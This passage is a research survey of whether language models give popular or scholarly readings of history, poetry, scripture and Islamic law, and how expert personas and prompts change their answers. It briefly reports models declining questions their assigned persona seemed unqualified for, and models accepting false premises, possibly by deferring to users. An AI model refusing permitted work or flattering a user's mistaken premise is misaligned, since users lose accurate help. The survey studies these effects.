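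For history, *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) comes closest to comparing plain and scholarly prompts. The study used conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles on the Night Attack at Târgoviște of 1462, when Vlad the Impaler raided the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. One tradition treats the raid as a victory and the other as a failed assassination. A model was asked to combine the claims, and a separate model rated each summary for neutrality, which meant reporting the disagreement and saying who holds which view.

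| Prompt | Neutrality (0–1) | Conflict preserved (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise these sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| State what each source claims and do not resolve the dispute | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain prompt, the model tended to adopt one side's version of the dispute. The perfect score in the last row is unsurprising, since that prompt specified exactly what the judge rewarded. The historian prompt is more interesting because it doubled the neutrality score without mentioning a dispute. The model evidently could report the disagreement but often didn't by default.

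But this test covered one battle, a model judged the summaries, and the researchers supplied both sides' claims, so writing the summaries required no recall. The score also measures balance, which can differ from scholarly judgment. When sources disagree about casualties, a historian may have good reason to believe one of them, and a summary that only attributes each figure would miss that reading and still score 1.00.

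Much stronger evidence on plain questions points the other way. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one nation claims, such as the radio, which Italians credit to Marconi and Russians to Popov. They asked in twelve languages, with no other instructions, and collected 75,896 usable answers. Only 4.6% gave a single name as settled fact, while 34.9% named a main inventor but also mentioned a rival or a dispute, and 60.5% presented the credit as unsettled.

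Many of the prompts, however, named two claimants ("Who invented X, A or B?"), which reveals that a dispute exists. With 21 disputes and twelve languages, only about 252 of the 1,380 prompts can have been the open question "Who invented X?". Even if every answer that gave one name as settled came from those prompts, about three-quarters of the answers to the open question would still have acknowledged a rival or a dispute. Models therefore do not always give the schoolbook answer to this kind of question. Disputed inventions may be an easy case, though, because the rival claims are widely known and appear in ordinary encyclopaedias.

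The language of the question strongly affected which names appeared. Models mentioned Popov in 85% of answers to Russian questions and in about half of the answers in other languages. Mentions of Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, rose by 19 points in Chinese. Marconi, Bell and Newton appeared in at least 98% of answers regardless of language. The models that left Popov out in English or Hindi usually had the information, since they produced it in Russian. This resembles the gap between default and scholarly answers, except that the missing name appeared after a change of language rather than a request for scholarship. Guey and colleagues do not claim that Popov is the better answer, so the result shows that models have information their default answers omit, but not whether that information is more scholarly.

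### Reproducing the critics

If a model is asked for the critics' view of Frost's "The Road Not Taken" and answers that the two roads are equal, it may have worked this out from the poem or may be repeating one of the many essays that say so. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, warn that a model may reproduce commentary from its training data when the work is familiar and canonical. They propose testing models on less familiar works and on works held out of training, and recording which sources a model had access to.

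Reproducing published commentary is enough to show that a model has the scholarly reading, and most human readers also got their view of Frost's roads from a critic. But it is very little evidence that the model can interpret the poem. A researcher could test this by rewriting the middle stanzas so that one road really is less worn. A model that still described the roads as equally worn would be reciting a familiar interpretation, in this case the scholarly one, without checking it against the text. LALA's altered passages work on the same principle, though Foster and colleagues don't sort the resulting errors by whether the model fell back on a popular or a scholarly reading.

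Less familiar works pose a different difficulty, because they may have no popular reading to compare with. Hershcovich and colleagues discuss a story by Karen Blixen, "The Supper at Elsinore", in which old Madam Bæk arrives in Copenhagen as if entering the "new Jerusalem". A reader can connect the biblical image with her approaching death, or enjoy the comedy of her inspecting heaven as she would a city street. Both readings can be right. The researchers propose that experts judge separately whether an answer contains errors, how well its evidence supports its reading, and how plausible the reading is. A marker could then credit a well-argued popular reading above a badly argued scholarly one, which counting scholarly answers does not allow. They say it still needs to be tested whether models repeatedly favour familiar or dominant readings.

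### Reading the past in its own terms

Modern readers often read historical texts anachronistically by default. The historian Quentin Skinner argued in 1969 that scholars were wrong to search old books of political thought for doctrines on modern themes and then praise or scold the writers for how close they came to those doctrines. He wanted historians to ask which argument a writer was joining and what the words meant to the people taking part in it.

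Inference Magazine's *Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model* applies Skinner's complaint to language models. Its author visited a Viking museum, wondered how anyone could set out across the sea in such a boat, and asked several AI systems to explain it in terms that would have made sense to the Vikings. The answers were full of Romantic ideas about the sublimity of nature, which belong to a period about nine centuries later.

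This request was clear, so it should have closed the gap if the gap were only a matter of asking. But the story is an anecdote, and the essay names no models and includes neither the prompt nor the answers. The task was also harder than giving a scholarly reading. A model might accurately report what historians think drove Viking voyages and still be unable, like many competent historians, to write about the sea as a Viking would have seen it.

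Research on that harder task gives the anecdote some support. In preliminary experiments, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that leading models could write convincingly as people of an earlier period when prompted to do so. *Chronologic* (2026), a newer benchmark of how well models represent the past, warns in its introduction that even models trained on old texts might struggle to write from a specific vantage point.

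Such answers are also difficult to judge. The 2025 study notes that even experts find it hard to say whether a passage suits its period. The Inference Magazine writer recognised the Romantic sea as an error because Romanticism is easy to spot, but worries that users would miss the same kind of error in a subject they knew less about.

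## Evidence from scripture and religious law

Researchers have asked language models plain questions about religion and, in separate studies, have asked them for scholarship on religious texts. No study seems to have done both with the same model and passage. The closest evidence comes from Islamic law, where a question can name a school of jurists or leave it unspecified.

### Plain questions about the Bible

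Complaints about default answers on the Bible go back at least to *Misreading Scripture with Artificial Eyes* (Christianity Today, 2023), which describes the errors ChatGPT made when asked to interpret the Sermon on the Mount. *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias* (Kurlberg, Schwáb et al., January 2026), a pilot study published by Bible Society, examined more systematically how four Bible apps answered questions on which churches disagree.

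The pilot used six questions, three on biblical theology and three asking for an explanation of particular verses, according to Creighton (2026), in *Bible Society backs testing of chatbots on scripture*. Examples given by Rees Green, in *Chatbots have ‘evangelical’ bias, says Bible Society*, ask how best to interpret the Bible, what it teaches about the equality of the sexes, and what Exodus 3–4 means "in my context". The researchers disguised their location to appear as users in other countries. They graded the answers on criteria including attention to the author's intention, application to life, and the use of one part of scripture to interpret another.

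Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* reports that the chatbots' answers leaned towards evangelical theology and tended to be conservative on sexuality. The answers regularly presented one approach as definitive and made little reference to historical or sacramental readings. An app's training material strongly influenced its answers. BibleGPT, for example, was trained on non-denominational evangelical Bible studies. But the general-purpose ChatGPT, which Christian Today lists among the chatbots tested, also gave more devout answers than the researchers expected, some of which began "Ah, the Bible!"

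The reported questions don't ask for the specialists' view, so the pilot covered only default answers and can't show whether the apps could have supplied the readings they left out. Six questions is also a small sample. A dedicated app may add its own instructions and material to the underlying model, so its answers may differ from the model's default answers.

An evangelical reading is also not necessarily a popular one, since evangelicals have their own specialists. Many of them use the historical-grammatical method, which looks for the author's intended meaning through grammar and historical setting. SharperIron's *Hermeneutic Priorities and Process in AI and LLMs* reports that ChatGPT, when asked for its default method of interpretation, first said it had no single one and then, when pressed, named the historical-grammatical method. A model's description of its own habits is poor evidence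 of what it does, and the Bible Society researchers found that the chatbots did not use their methods consistently.

### Questions that do not mention religion

On everyday questions, general-purpose models tend to do the opposite and leave religion out. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, put 807 questions about health, money, relationships, faith and other parts of a good life to 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The lead researchers work for Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. They call the models' usual manner *procedural secularism*, meaning that the models avoid theological commitments, put the individual's autonomy and well-being first, and rely on the language of therapy or moral consensus.

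In one of their examples, a user has been hurt by a close friend and is struggling to forgive. A typical model recommends forgiveness for the sake of the user's own healing and suggests keeping a journal or seeing a therapist. The answer that scores well on their benchmark cites Ephesians 4:32 on forgiving as one has been forgiven, and recommends prayer and perhaps talking to a pastor.

Other models, acting as expert judges, scored the answers under two sets of criteria. The average score was 78 out of 100 under pluralistic criteria and 61 under Christian ones. The difference was largest for questions about faith (79 versus 48) and smallest for questions about health (80 versus 75).

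The researchers changed the marking scheme but not the prompts, so this 17-point fall doesn't measure the gap between default and elicited answers. When a question doesn't mention religion and the marking scheme rewards theological grounding, a secular answer will lose marks whether or not the model could have given a theological one. Skytland and colleagues say that models can produce confessional content when directly prompted, but they didn't measure this. They leave to future work a comparison between plain questions and the same questions with an instruction to respond from a Christian perspective.

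That comparison would be useful, but it would measure something other than the scholarly gap. A model told to answer as a Christian might recommend prayer and cite Ephesians without mentioning that many scholars doubt Paul wrote the letter. And a historian's account of Ephesians might not help someone trying to forgive a friend.

A university consortium outside Gloo has reported the same omission. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* describes a survey of 1,125 Americans, most of whom expected religious perspectives in answers to ethical questions. Nearly all the models tested gave none in their default answers. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that the consortium also found that when people ask about conversion, models steer them towards some faiths and away from others.

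So models may sound devout when asked about a Bible verse and secular when asked about forgiveness. This conclusion is tentative because the studies used different questions and different systems. If it is right, even the wording of a plain question influences whether the answer comes from a believer's point of view. None of these studies reports asking about Isaiah 7:14, so it is unclear whether the answer to that question would sound devout or secular.

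### A request for the specialist literature

James McGrath, a New Testament scholar, explicitly asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Grok for a literature review on a topic he had published on, whether the Gospel of John's view of Christ is adoptionist. He describes the test in the Patheos post *John's Adoptionist Christology?*. Adoptionists hold that Jesus was a human being whom God raised to the status of Son. The usual view is that John presents a Son who existed before creation and became human. The post is undated, but the test took place in February 2025 or later, because McGrath used ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which OpenAI launched that month.

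Grok consulted Wikipedia, Britannica and two devotional websites, GotQuestions and Desiring God. It eventually cited the New Testament scholars D. A. Carson and Leon Morris. Perplexity drew heavily on The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, and cited a book by Mike Bird that McGrath had already criticised for overlooking the relevant scholarship.

ChatGPT first asked McGrath what scope he wanted, then worked for much longer than the other two. Its bibliography had six items, including Reginald Fuller's 1976 essay, Francis Watson's "Is John's Christology Adoptionist?" (1987), Pamela Kinlaw's 2005 book, and a 1996 article by McGrath himself. It concluded that an adoptionist reading is "at best forced".

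McGrath disagrees with that conclusion because he finds the adoptionist reading plausible, but he acknowledges that his view is in the minority. Most specialists side with ordinary Christian readers on this question, so ChatGPT was right to report that the incarnational reading dominates. The three systems differed in whether they told the user which specialists had argued the point and where. McGrath did not try a plain question, so there is no default answer to compare with these. He gave each system one prompt, and ChatGPT's research mode may have had more time and searched more than whatever modes he used in the others.

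The test shows that an explicit request can fail when a system searches the web. According to the steps Grok displayed, it searched for "adoptionism in the Gospel of John" and got ten weak, generic results. If that display is accurate, Grok had dropped the request for a literature review by the time it searched, though McGrath doubts that such displays show how a model really reasons. The web has many sermons and devotional pages on John, and a search without scholarly terms tends to find those first.

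ChatGPT seems to have been lucky in its sources. McGrath thinks it did well because it found a post by the blogger Michael Kok that lists the specialist works, and then adopted Kok's judgement. McGrath's own books on the subject never came up. He concludes that a model's literature review can only be as good as the best material online outside paywalls. This is too strong for a model that answers without searching, since its training data may include work that a search can't reach. Running the same request with web search off would show whether Watson's essay was in Grok's training data but went unused because the search results led Grok to other sources.

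### Guidance from an expert

In *Investigating Expert-in-the-Loop LLM Discourse Patterns for Ancient Intertextual Analysis*, Umphrey, Roberts and Roberts (2024) guided Claude Opus step by step through pairs of ancient Greek passages, asking it for quotations, allusions, signs that one passage depended on the other, and rare words they shared. A specialist in biblical texts judged the results.

One pair was Luke 18:9–14, the parable of the Pharisee and the tax collector, and Romans 3:19–5:11, where Paul argues that people are justified by faith. Most scholars think that the two passages share ideas but that neither writer used the other's text. Claude identified that both use the Greek words for "justify" and "sinner" and reject boasting about one's own righteousness. It also linked the verb in the tax collector's plea for mercy to a related noun in Romans 3:25, which English Bibles often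 translate as "propitiation". Each word occurs only twice in the New Testament.

Claude added more when prompted further. When asked to narrow the Romans passage to the part with the most connections, it chose 3:21–4:8. When asked about the verses after the parable, it linked Jesus's remark that what is impossible for people is possible for God with Paul's claim that God justifies the ungodly. Its one clear mistake was to count Paul's references to Abraham as a link, although Luke's parable doesn't mention him. Like most scholars, it never claimed that one text depended directly on the other.

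Claude was less cautious with a different pair of passages. It concluded that 1 Peter 2:4–8 drew on Matthew 7 because both use images of stones, but the stones in 1 Peter come from quotations of the Hebrew Bible.

These answers were all elicited, and the experts supplied much of what made them scholarly. They chose the two passages, provided the Greek and told the model to look for rare words, which led it to the link with Romans 3:25. Someone who just asks what the parable means gives the model none of this. The default answer could be a lesson about humility, but Umphrey and colleagues had no reason to ask for it because they wanted a research tool.

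One experiment tested whether Claude could only repeat published commentary. A model wrote a new parable in Greek about a fish and a tree, using some words and motifs from Matthew 7. Asked to compare the two texts, Claude found several of the shared features, including the fish, the fruitful tree, and the likeness between deep roots and a foundation of rock. It also described the Greek word for "good" as rare, though the word occurs 101 times in the New Testament. Claude could therefore do some comparison without help from earlier scholarship, but its statements about vocabulary needed checking.

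Chen (2026), in *Can AI Perform Inductive Bible Study?*, guided ChatGPT through inductive Bible study, an established method of interpretation that works from a text's structure to its meaning. Chen had ChatGPT divide the Gospel of Matthew and its thirteenth chapter into parts, identify the main structural relationships, and then interpret the Parable of the Sower. He concludes that ChatGPT can be a valuable research assistant but can't replace human scholars. The study aimed to assess ChatGPT at these tasks, not to compare the results with its answer to a plain question about the parable.

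Asking for an academic answer may also change the tone more than the reading. In a 2023 post for Patheos, McGrath asked ChatGPT for a "purely secular academic commentary" on the Good Samaritan. The response said it would cover literary elements and historical context, then opened by calling the parable a well-known story that has transcended its religious origins. That opening is secular, but a historian of first-century Judaism would be unlikely to begin with it.

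### Schools of Islamic law

Islamic law is useful for studying the gap because it formally recognises more than one right answer. Sunni jurisprudence has four main schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and Sunni Muslims regard all four as valid even where their rulings differ. For example, the Hanbali school holds that each man must pray the five daily prayers in congregation, the Shafi'i school treats this as an obligation on the community as a whole, and the Maliki school only recommends it.

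In *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on their benchmark of 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic. In 800 of the questions on law, the prompt asks for the ruling on a topic without naming a school, and each of the four options is the correct ruling in one school, so no choice counts as wrong. The researchers record how often a model picks each school's ruling. A model with no preference should pick each about 25% of the time. Other questions name a school and have a single right answer.

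The models did not share a favourite school of law. Gemini 3 Flash divided its choices almost evenly, GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi ruling 32–33% of the time. After correcting for 26 tests, Abdelaal and colleagues found a statistically significant preference in only one model, Claude Opus 4.5.

These results don't fit together. The test they used, chi-squared, measures how far a set of counts is from an even split, and Claude's value was 16.06. If GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling in 35.6% of 800 questions, it did so about 285 times, where an even split would give 200. Even if it divided the rest equally among the other schools, at about 172 each, its value would be

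(285 − 200)²/200 + 3 × (172 − 200)²/200 ≈ 48

That is three times Claude's. Either the percentages or the tests must be based on far fewer than 800 answers, so it is safer to conclude that preferences vary between models than to say which models have them.

If GPT-5.1's preference is real, ignorance of the other schools doesn't explain it. On questions about a particular school, it was right 77% of the time for the Hanafi school, 83% for the Maliki and Shafi'i schools, and 84% for the Hanbali. But it was less likely to choose a Maliki ruling when the question didn't specify a school. A Maliki user who doesn't name their school could therefore get a Hanbali ruling even when the model knows the Maliki one.

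This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing default and elicited answers. But the two sets contain different questions, so nobody can tell whether naming the school changed the answer on a given topic. Models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not say that the schools differ, as a careful jurist might. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that picking a ruling from a list tests only recognition.

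### False premises about law books

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) handles disagreement between schools by tying most questions to a particular book or jurist. Its 718 test items draw on 38 legal texts from the four Sunni schools and the Twelver, Zaydi and Zahiri schools. One item asks for the conditions that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, set for a valid advance-payment sale. A judge model compares the meaning of each answer with a reference answer, so a correct account of a different school's rule gets no credit.

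The best of nine models got 67.65% right and made up material in 21.25% of its answers. Several got under 35% right. Models did worst on tasks that require exact knowledge of a text, such as listing the conditions for a contract, and better on some that call for explanation. Elmahjub and colleagues think that long, general reasoning hides a lack of precise knowledge.

Adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved only two of the nine models by more than one percentage point, and the researchers conclude that prompting can't make up for missing knowledge. Worked examples are not a request for scholarship, but such a request would have added little because the questions already name the text and use its technical terms. The researchers also favoured texts that people seldom discuss online, to reduce the chance that models had memorised them. For works this obscure, the gap may be small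 because the model can't give the scholarly answer however one asks.

A further 51 questions contain a false premise. One is about how the scholar al-Hilli organised the sayings in *Al-Kafi*, which is by al-Kulayni. Six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of these premises, and the worst accepted 44 of the 51 (86%). Worked examples raised acceptance by about 3.5 percentage points.

Models that accepted more false premises also did worse overall, with a correlation of −0.87 across the nine. Lack of knowledge about the books may explain this, but weaker models may also defer more to users, which would produce the same correlation. The benchmark also includes direct questions about who wrote many of the books, which could be used to separate these explanations in the same way as the follow-up questions about Othello.

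## What an expert persona changes

Starting a prompt with "You are a professor of Hebrew Bible" could change a model's answer about Isaiah 7:14 in three ways. The model might retrieve a fact it would otherwise have missed, such as the meaning of *'almah*. It might assume a different audience and include the war of 735 BC, which it would have left out for a churchgoer. Either change could bring out the scholarly reading. Or the model might change only its style and still present the verse as a prophecy of a virgin birth, using the vocabulary of a journal article, which can make the popular reading sound learned.

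### Retrieving facts

Leading chatbot makers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, often encourage users to assign chatbots roles such as "math teacher" or "tax expert", according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. The magazine describes a December 2025 study in which researchers from Wharton's Generative AI Labs tested this advice on six models, using nearly 200 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader test.

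Expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy over a prompt without one. Matching the expert to the subject, such as a "physics expert" for physics questions, made little difference. Less knowledgeable roles often lowered accuracy, and a toddler role did so in four of the six models. Models given the wrong kind of expert role sometimes declined to answer because the role lacked the expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. A researcher who uses one persona for a whole collection of texts risks similar refusals, since a "professor of American poetry" might decline a question about Isaiah.

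Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report that personas made models less accurate. They tested six open models, most with seven or eight billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a minimal one ("You are a humanities scholar") and 66.3% with one about 150 tokens long. They suggest that a persona shifts a model toward following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts, but they didn't test this. They also propose a way to train the useful effects of personas into a model.

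Those three figures appear to come from Qwen2.5-7B. In the paper's main table, it scores 71.7% without a persona and 69.0% with expert personas. The whole drop comes from the social sciences and a miscellaneous category, where the "expert" persona described a helpful assistant. Qwen's humanities score was 63.6% with or without the scholar persona, although Hu and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that accuracy fell in all four subject groups.

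Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in the humanities fell from 65.1% to 50.6% with the scholar persona. But its average across all twelve personas in the study, including a software engineer and a safety monitor, was 48.1%, so for this model the drop seems to come from having any persona rather than from being a scholar. The researchers also scored models by comparing the probabilities they gave to the letters A to D. The models never wrote an answer, so they could not benefit from any extra reasoning a persona might encourage.

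Hu and colleagues report that scores for humanities answers fell by 0.20 points out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, and they count this as damage to factual recall. The evidence for this is weak because only ten of the questions were on the humanities, and another model marked the answers for helpfulness, depth and clarity as well as accuracy. In the main table, Qwen's score fell further, from 8.40 to 7.55, while the score of one of the two reasoning models rose from 6.65 to 7.35. The table gives margins of about 0.4 and 0.5 for Qwen's two scores.

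Larger models fare better with expert personas. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger et al., 2025) tested nine open models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, on 27 tasks. The personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Personas written for the individual question, such as "an expert in Minoan civilization", helped more than general ones, but each step towards greater specialisation added only 0.8 percentage points on average. In history, expert personas either improved each model's scores or did not harm them.

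Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave models irrelevant personas, consisting of a name or a favourite colour. These often lowered scores, in the worst case by almost 30 points. An experiment that compares a prompt with a professor persona to a prompt with no persona may therefore mix the effect of expertise with the effect of adding any sentence to the prompt.

This evidence gives little reason to expect a persona to supply facts. A persona adds nothing to what a model has learned, so it could only help the model retrieve that knowledge, and on these tests it rarely did.

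### The assumed audience

An expert persona specifies the speaker but not the audience. A professor of Hebrew Bible would choose different facts for colleagues, first-year students or a reporter. The available evidence on the effect of audience comes from prompts that describe the user instead of the model.

Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, asked six models from four companies how to quit smoking, with a line about the user before each question. One user was a 40-year-old office manager with no medical background, another a 40-year-old pulmonologist who smoked in secret. A program checked each answer for seven kinds of fact, such as withdrawal symptoms and nicotine replacement. Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer kinds of fact than novices. The difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 4.17 for novices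 and 2.74 for experts. GPT-5.5 gave experts slightly more.

Yousefi and colleagues suggest that the models assume an expert already knows the basics. They don't claim to have isolated the effect of expertise, because the users also differed in occupation and smoking history. Age had a larger effect on whether the models mentioned prescription medicines. All six named them less often to 16-year-olds than to adults, and GPT-5.5's rate was 22% for teenagers and 88% for users aged 40 or 68. Caution is medically reasonable because these drugs are not approved for adolescents. But the models could plainly supply the information, and whether they did depended partly on who seemed to be asking.

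A model's internal activations also vary with the profession a user states. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) added "For reference, I am a [profession]" to professional questions and measured how strongly the activations matched a pattern associated with expertise. For nearly all professions, the match was stronger when the stated job was relevant to the question than when it wasn't. This measurement doesn't show whether the answers changed.

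If models treat readers of Isaiah as they treated smokers, researchers could undercount the scholarly reading in answers addressed to specialists. A model writing for Hebraists might skip the meaning of *'almah* as too elementary and start with whether the child was Hezekiah. A marker looking for "young woman, not necessarily a virgin" would then record the reading as absent, even though the whole answer depended on it.

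### Sounding like a specialist

Changes in style are easier to find. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that expert roles made open-ended answers longer and more cautious, with more context. The answers scored higher for depth of expertise but lower for clarity and directness. The gains in depth seemed more closely tied to the answers' style than to their facts.

In an example from Hu and colleagues, Qwen was asked for an email requesting feedback on a quarterly report. It wrote two plain sentences, which the judge scored 7 out of 10. With the persona of a professional writer, it added a subject line, "I hope this email finds you well" and a list of points to comment on, and scored 9. The second email may well be better. Across the whole test, long personas raised scores most in extracting information (0.65 points) and in science and engineering (0.60). The researchers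 attribute the science gain to structure that the judge preferred but that added no new facts.

A model in the role of a professor could write of Frost's poem that "the untrodden path figures the sovereign self against the claims of convention". This is the graduation-speech reading in more academic language. A marker who gives credit for depth might still score it above a plain sentence saying that the two roads were equally worn. The gap would then appear to have closed even though the reading had not changed.

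Cautious wording can also mislead a marker. "Some critics complicate this view" sounds scholarly, but it is as weak as answering "yes" when asked whether critics disagree.

### When the question leaves the reading open

In the Knowledge at Wharton article, Lennart Meincke, one of the study's researchers, says that a lawyer and a doctor should give the same answer when asked for the capital of the United Kingdom. A bishop and a historian, however, could answer differently about Isaiah 7:14 without either knowing less. Each question on the multiple-choice tests has one correct answer, listed among the options, so a persona can only help or hinder the model in choosing it. With a plain question about a text, a persona could indicate whose reading the user wants without improving the model's recall of facts, and the benchmark results can't rule this out.

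In the summaries of the Night Attack at Târgoviște, telling the model to write as a peer-reviewed historian made it report a disagreement it had mostly smoothed over before. But other evidence suggests that a job title alone does little. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues had three open models take on the roles of 31 characters and decide which of two stories was more like a third. They compared the choices with a benchmark's answer key. The "Literary Critic" and an eighth-grader described as "not the best student" both matched the key 66.6% of the time.

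The personas that differed most from the key were a feminist critic (63.6%), whose prompt also said to look for gender-related dynamics, and a postcolonial critic (64.3%), whose prompt also said to look for global power dynamics. Upravitelev and colleagues acknowledge that these critics may have found valid similarities that the key leaves out. The differences are only a few points, but they suggest that the instruction attached to a role may matter more than the role itself.

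The most useful experiment on this question, in *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026), used allegories, stories that represent something other than their literal events. A model wrote 270 fantasy and science-fiction stories about 27 historical events without naming them. In one about the Emergency in India, a Matriarch rules by decree while her ambitious son forces "Soul-Binding" rituals on the population. Readers who know about Indira Gandhi, her son Sanjay and the forced sterilisations of the 1970s should recognise it. The researchers acknowledge that the stories are not subtle.

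Seven models then interpreted the stories under three prompts, which the paper's appendix gives in full:

- The "deep reader" prompt asked what the model thought of the story and told it to analyse the story in depth. It assigned no role, so it is close to a plain question.
- The critic prompt said "You are a famous critic working for New York Times" and asked for an in-depth analysis.
- The historian prompt made the model an expert historian from Harvard and asked it to determine whether the author was alluding to a historical event.

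The table shows how often each model identified the event.

| Model | Deep reader | Critic | Historian, asked about an allusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.2% | 1.1% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 8.1% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.9% | 25.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.2% | 11.1% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.8% | 61.5% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.1% | 14.1% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 44.8% | 65.2% |

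GPT-5 mini recognised the event in about one story in twenty when it only analysed the stories, and in almost two-thirds when asked whether there was an allusion. The stories were new, so it could not have been repeating published criticism of them. It had enough historical knowledge to find the hidden meaning in most of them, but usually didn't mention it, or perhaps didn't look for it, unless asked. This is the clearest case so far of an interpretation that models can produce but tend not to give by default.

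The critic persona explains little of that difference. Averaged over the seven models, it raised recognition by about 2 points, compared with 37 for the historian prompt. Recognition rose for both GPT-5 models but stayed roughly level or fell for the other five. GPT-5's gain of almost 17 points is too large to dismiss, and a smaller set of 54 stories written by GPT-5 itself showed a gain of 9. Perhaps GPT-5 associates newspaper critics more strongly than the other models do with looking for politics in a story, such as one about a wicked Matriarch.

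Ahuja and colleagues also gave the interpreting model a name, taken from a character the story-writing system had devised to witness the real event, so the name suited the event's country. With the deep reader prompt, adding a name raised GPT-5's score from 44.8% to 61.1%, almost exactly as much as making it a famous critic did. A name would be irrelevant in a maths test, but here it gives a clue about where to look. "Professor of Hebrew Bible" gives a similar clue, because it directs the model to the Hebrew text and away from Matthew's use of it.

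These results don't transfer directly to Frost or Isaiah. An allegory written to order has a correct answer, the event in the writer's instructions, but no popular reading and no body of scholarship. A critic who discussed the Matriarch as a study of power would have scored zero, even if the analysis was good. Every story contained an allusion, so the experiment can't show how often the historian prompt would lead a model to report one that wasn't there.

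### Separating the persona from the request

The historian prompt combines a role with a question that reveals what kind of meaning to look for, which puts it well up the ladder of prompts. To find out which part did the work, a researcher would need to vary them independently. For Isaiah 7:14, this takes four prompts:

| | No request for scholarship | Explicit request |
|---|---|---|
| **No persona** | What does Isaiah 7:14 mean? | What do specialists hold that Isaiah 7:14 means? |
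| **Expert persona** | You are a professor of Hebrew Bible. What does Isaiah 7:14 mean? | You are a professor of Hebrew Bible. What do specialists hold that Isaiah 7:14 means? |

Ahuja and colleagues ran close equivalents of two conditions: one with no persona and no question about an allusion, and one with a historian persona and that question. GPT-5 scored 48 points higher in the second. If the historian persona helps GPT-5 as much as the critic persona did, it accounts for about 17 of those points and the question accounts for the other 31. Under the same assumption, the persona accounts for none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 20-point rise.

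With all four prompts no such assumption is necessary. With *D* again standing for default answers, let *P* be the rate of scholarly readings for the persona alone, *R* for the request alone and *B* for both. Then

effect of the persona alone = P − D

effect of the persona once the prompt requests scholarship = B − R

Comparing an expert persona with an explicit request for the scholarly reading helps show how the persona works. If the persona mainly signals that the user wants a specialist's view, it should add little once the user asks for that view directly. If it helps the model retrieve facts, it should still help when combined with the request. Suppose the model gives the scholarly reading 30% of the time with the plain question, 40% with the persona, 80% with the request and 82% with both. The persona adds 10 points on its own but only 2 when combined with the request, so it was probably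 acting as an indirect request. The test would have to include some difficult texts, because the persona can't raise the rate if the model already gives the scholarly reading every time it is asked.

An 8-point difference between the two effects is hard to detect. With 100 questions, the margin of error, calculated as for the net gap, is about 17 points. Reducing it to 8 points takes roughly 450 questions.

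Adding an irrelevant expert, such as a marine biologist, would show how using any persona at all changes the answers. Adding a line that names the listeners ("you are speaking to first-year students", "you are speaking to colleagues") would vary the audience while keeping the speaker the same. To keep style from affecting the scores, someone other than the markers could reduce each answer to its claims, for example that the two roads were equally worn or that the sign was meant for Ahaz, and the markers would see only those claims.

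The researcher must also choose which expert the persona imitates. A professor of Hebrew Bible, a Catholic theologian and an evangelical seminary teacher can all be specialists in Isaiah, but accurate imitations of them could explain the young woman in Isaiah 7:14 differently. Testing all three personas would show how much the "scholarly" answer depends on the choice of expert.

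## Why the popular reading comes out first

Popular readings may come first because they are more common in a model's training text. The model may also answer like the people who usually write about the question, or its post-training may have rewarded familiar answers. And a short answer may have room for only one reading. These causes can act together. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on interpretations of famous texts. The evidence so far comes from general questions, arithmetic and jokes.

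### Frequency in the training text

If most pages about a Bible passage give the popular reading, a base model trained on them should usually give it too. McGrath (2025), in *ChatGPT and Biblical Studies*, writes that it is generally good to reflect the consensus of biblical scholarship, but "the preponderance of sermons do not do this". The remark, which AI and Faith's *Ancient Texts and Modern Tools* quotes, is an expert's impression of sermons rather than a count of what is in any model's training text.

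Such counts are rare, and people tend to infer the influence of training data from the models' answers. AI and Faith describes a study in which A. G. Elrod asked five models to add five commandments to the biblical ten. He found that they emphasised mercy and care for creation, and attributed this to their training data. *Reading the Sermon on the Mount with ChatGPT*, in The Biblical Mind, finds that ChatGPT mirrors the habits of the North American church and of Western scholars. Both may be right, but post-training could produce the same patterns.

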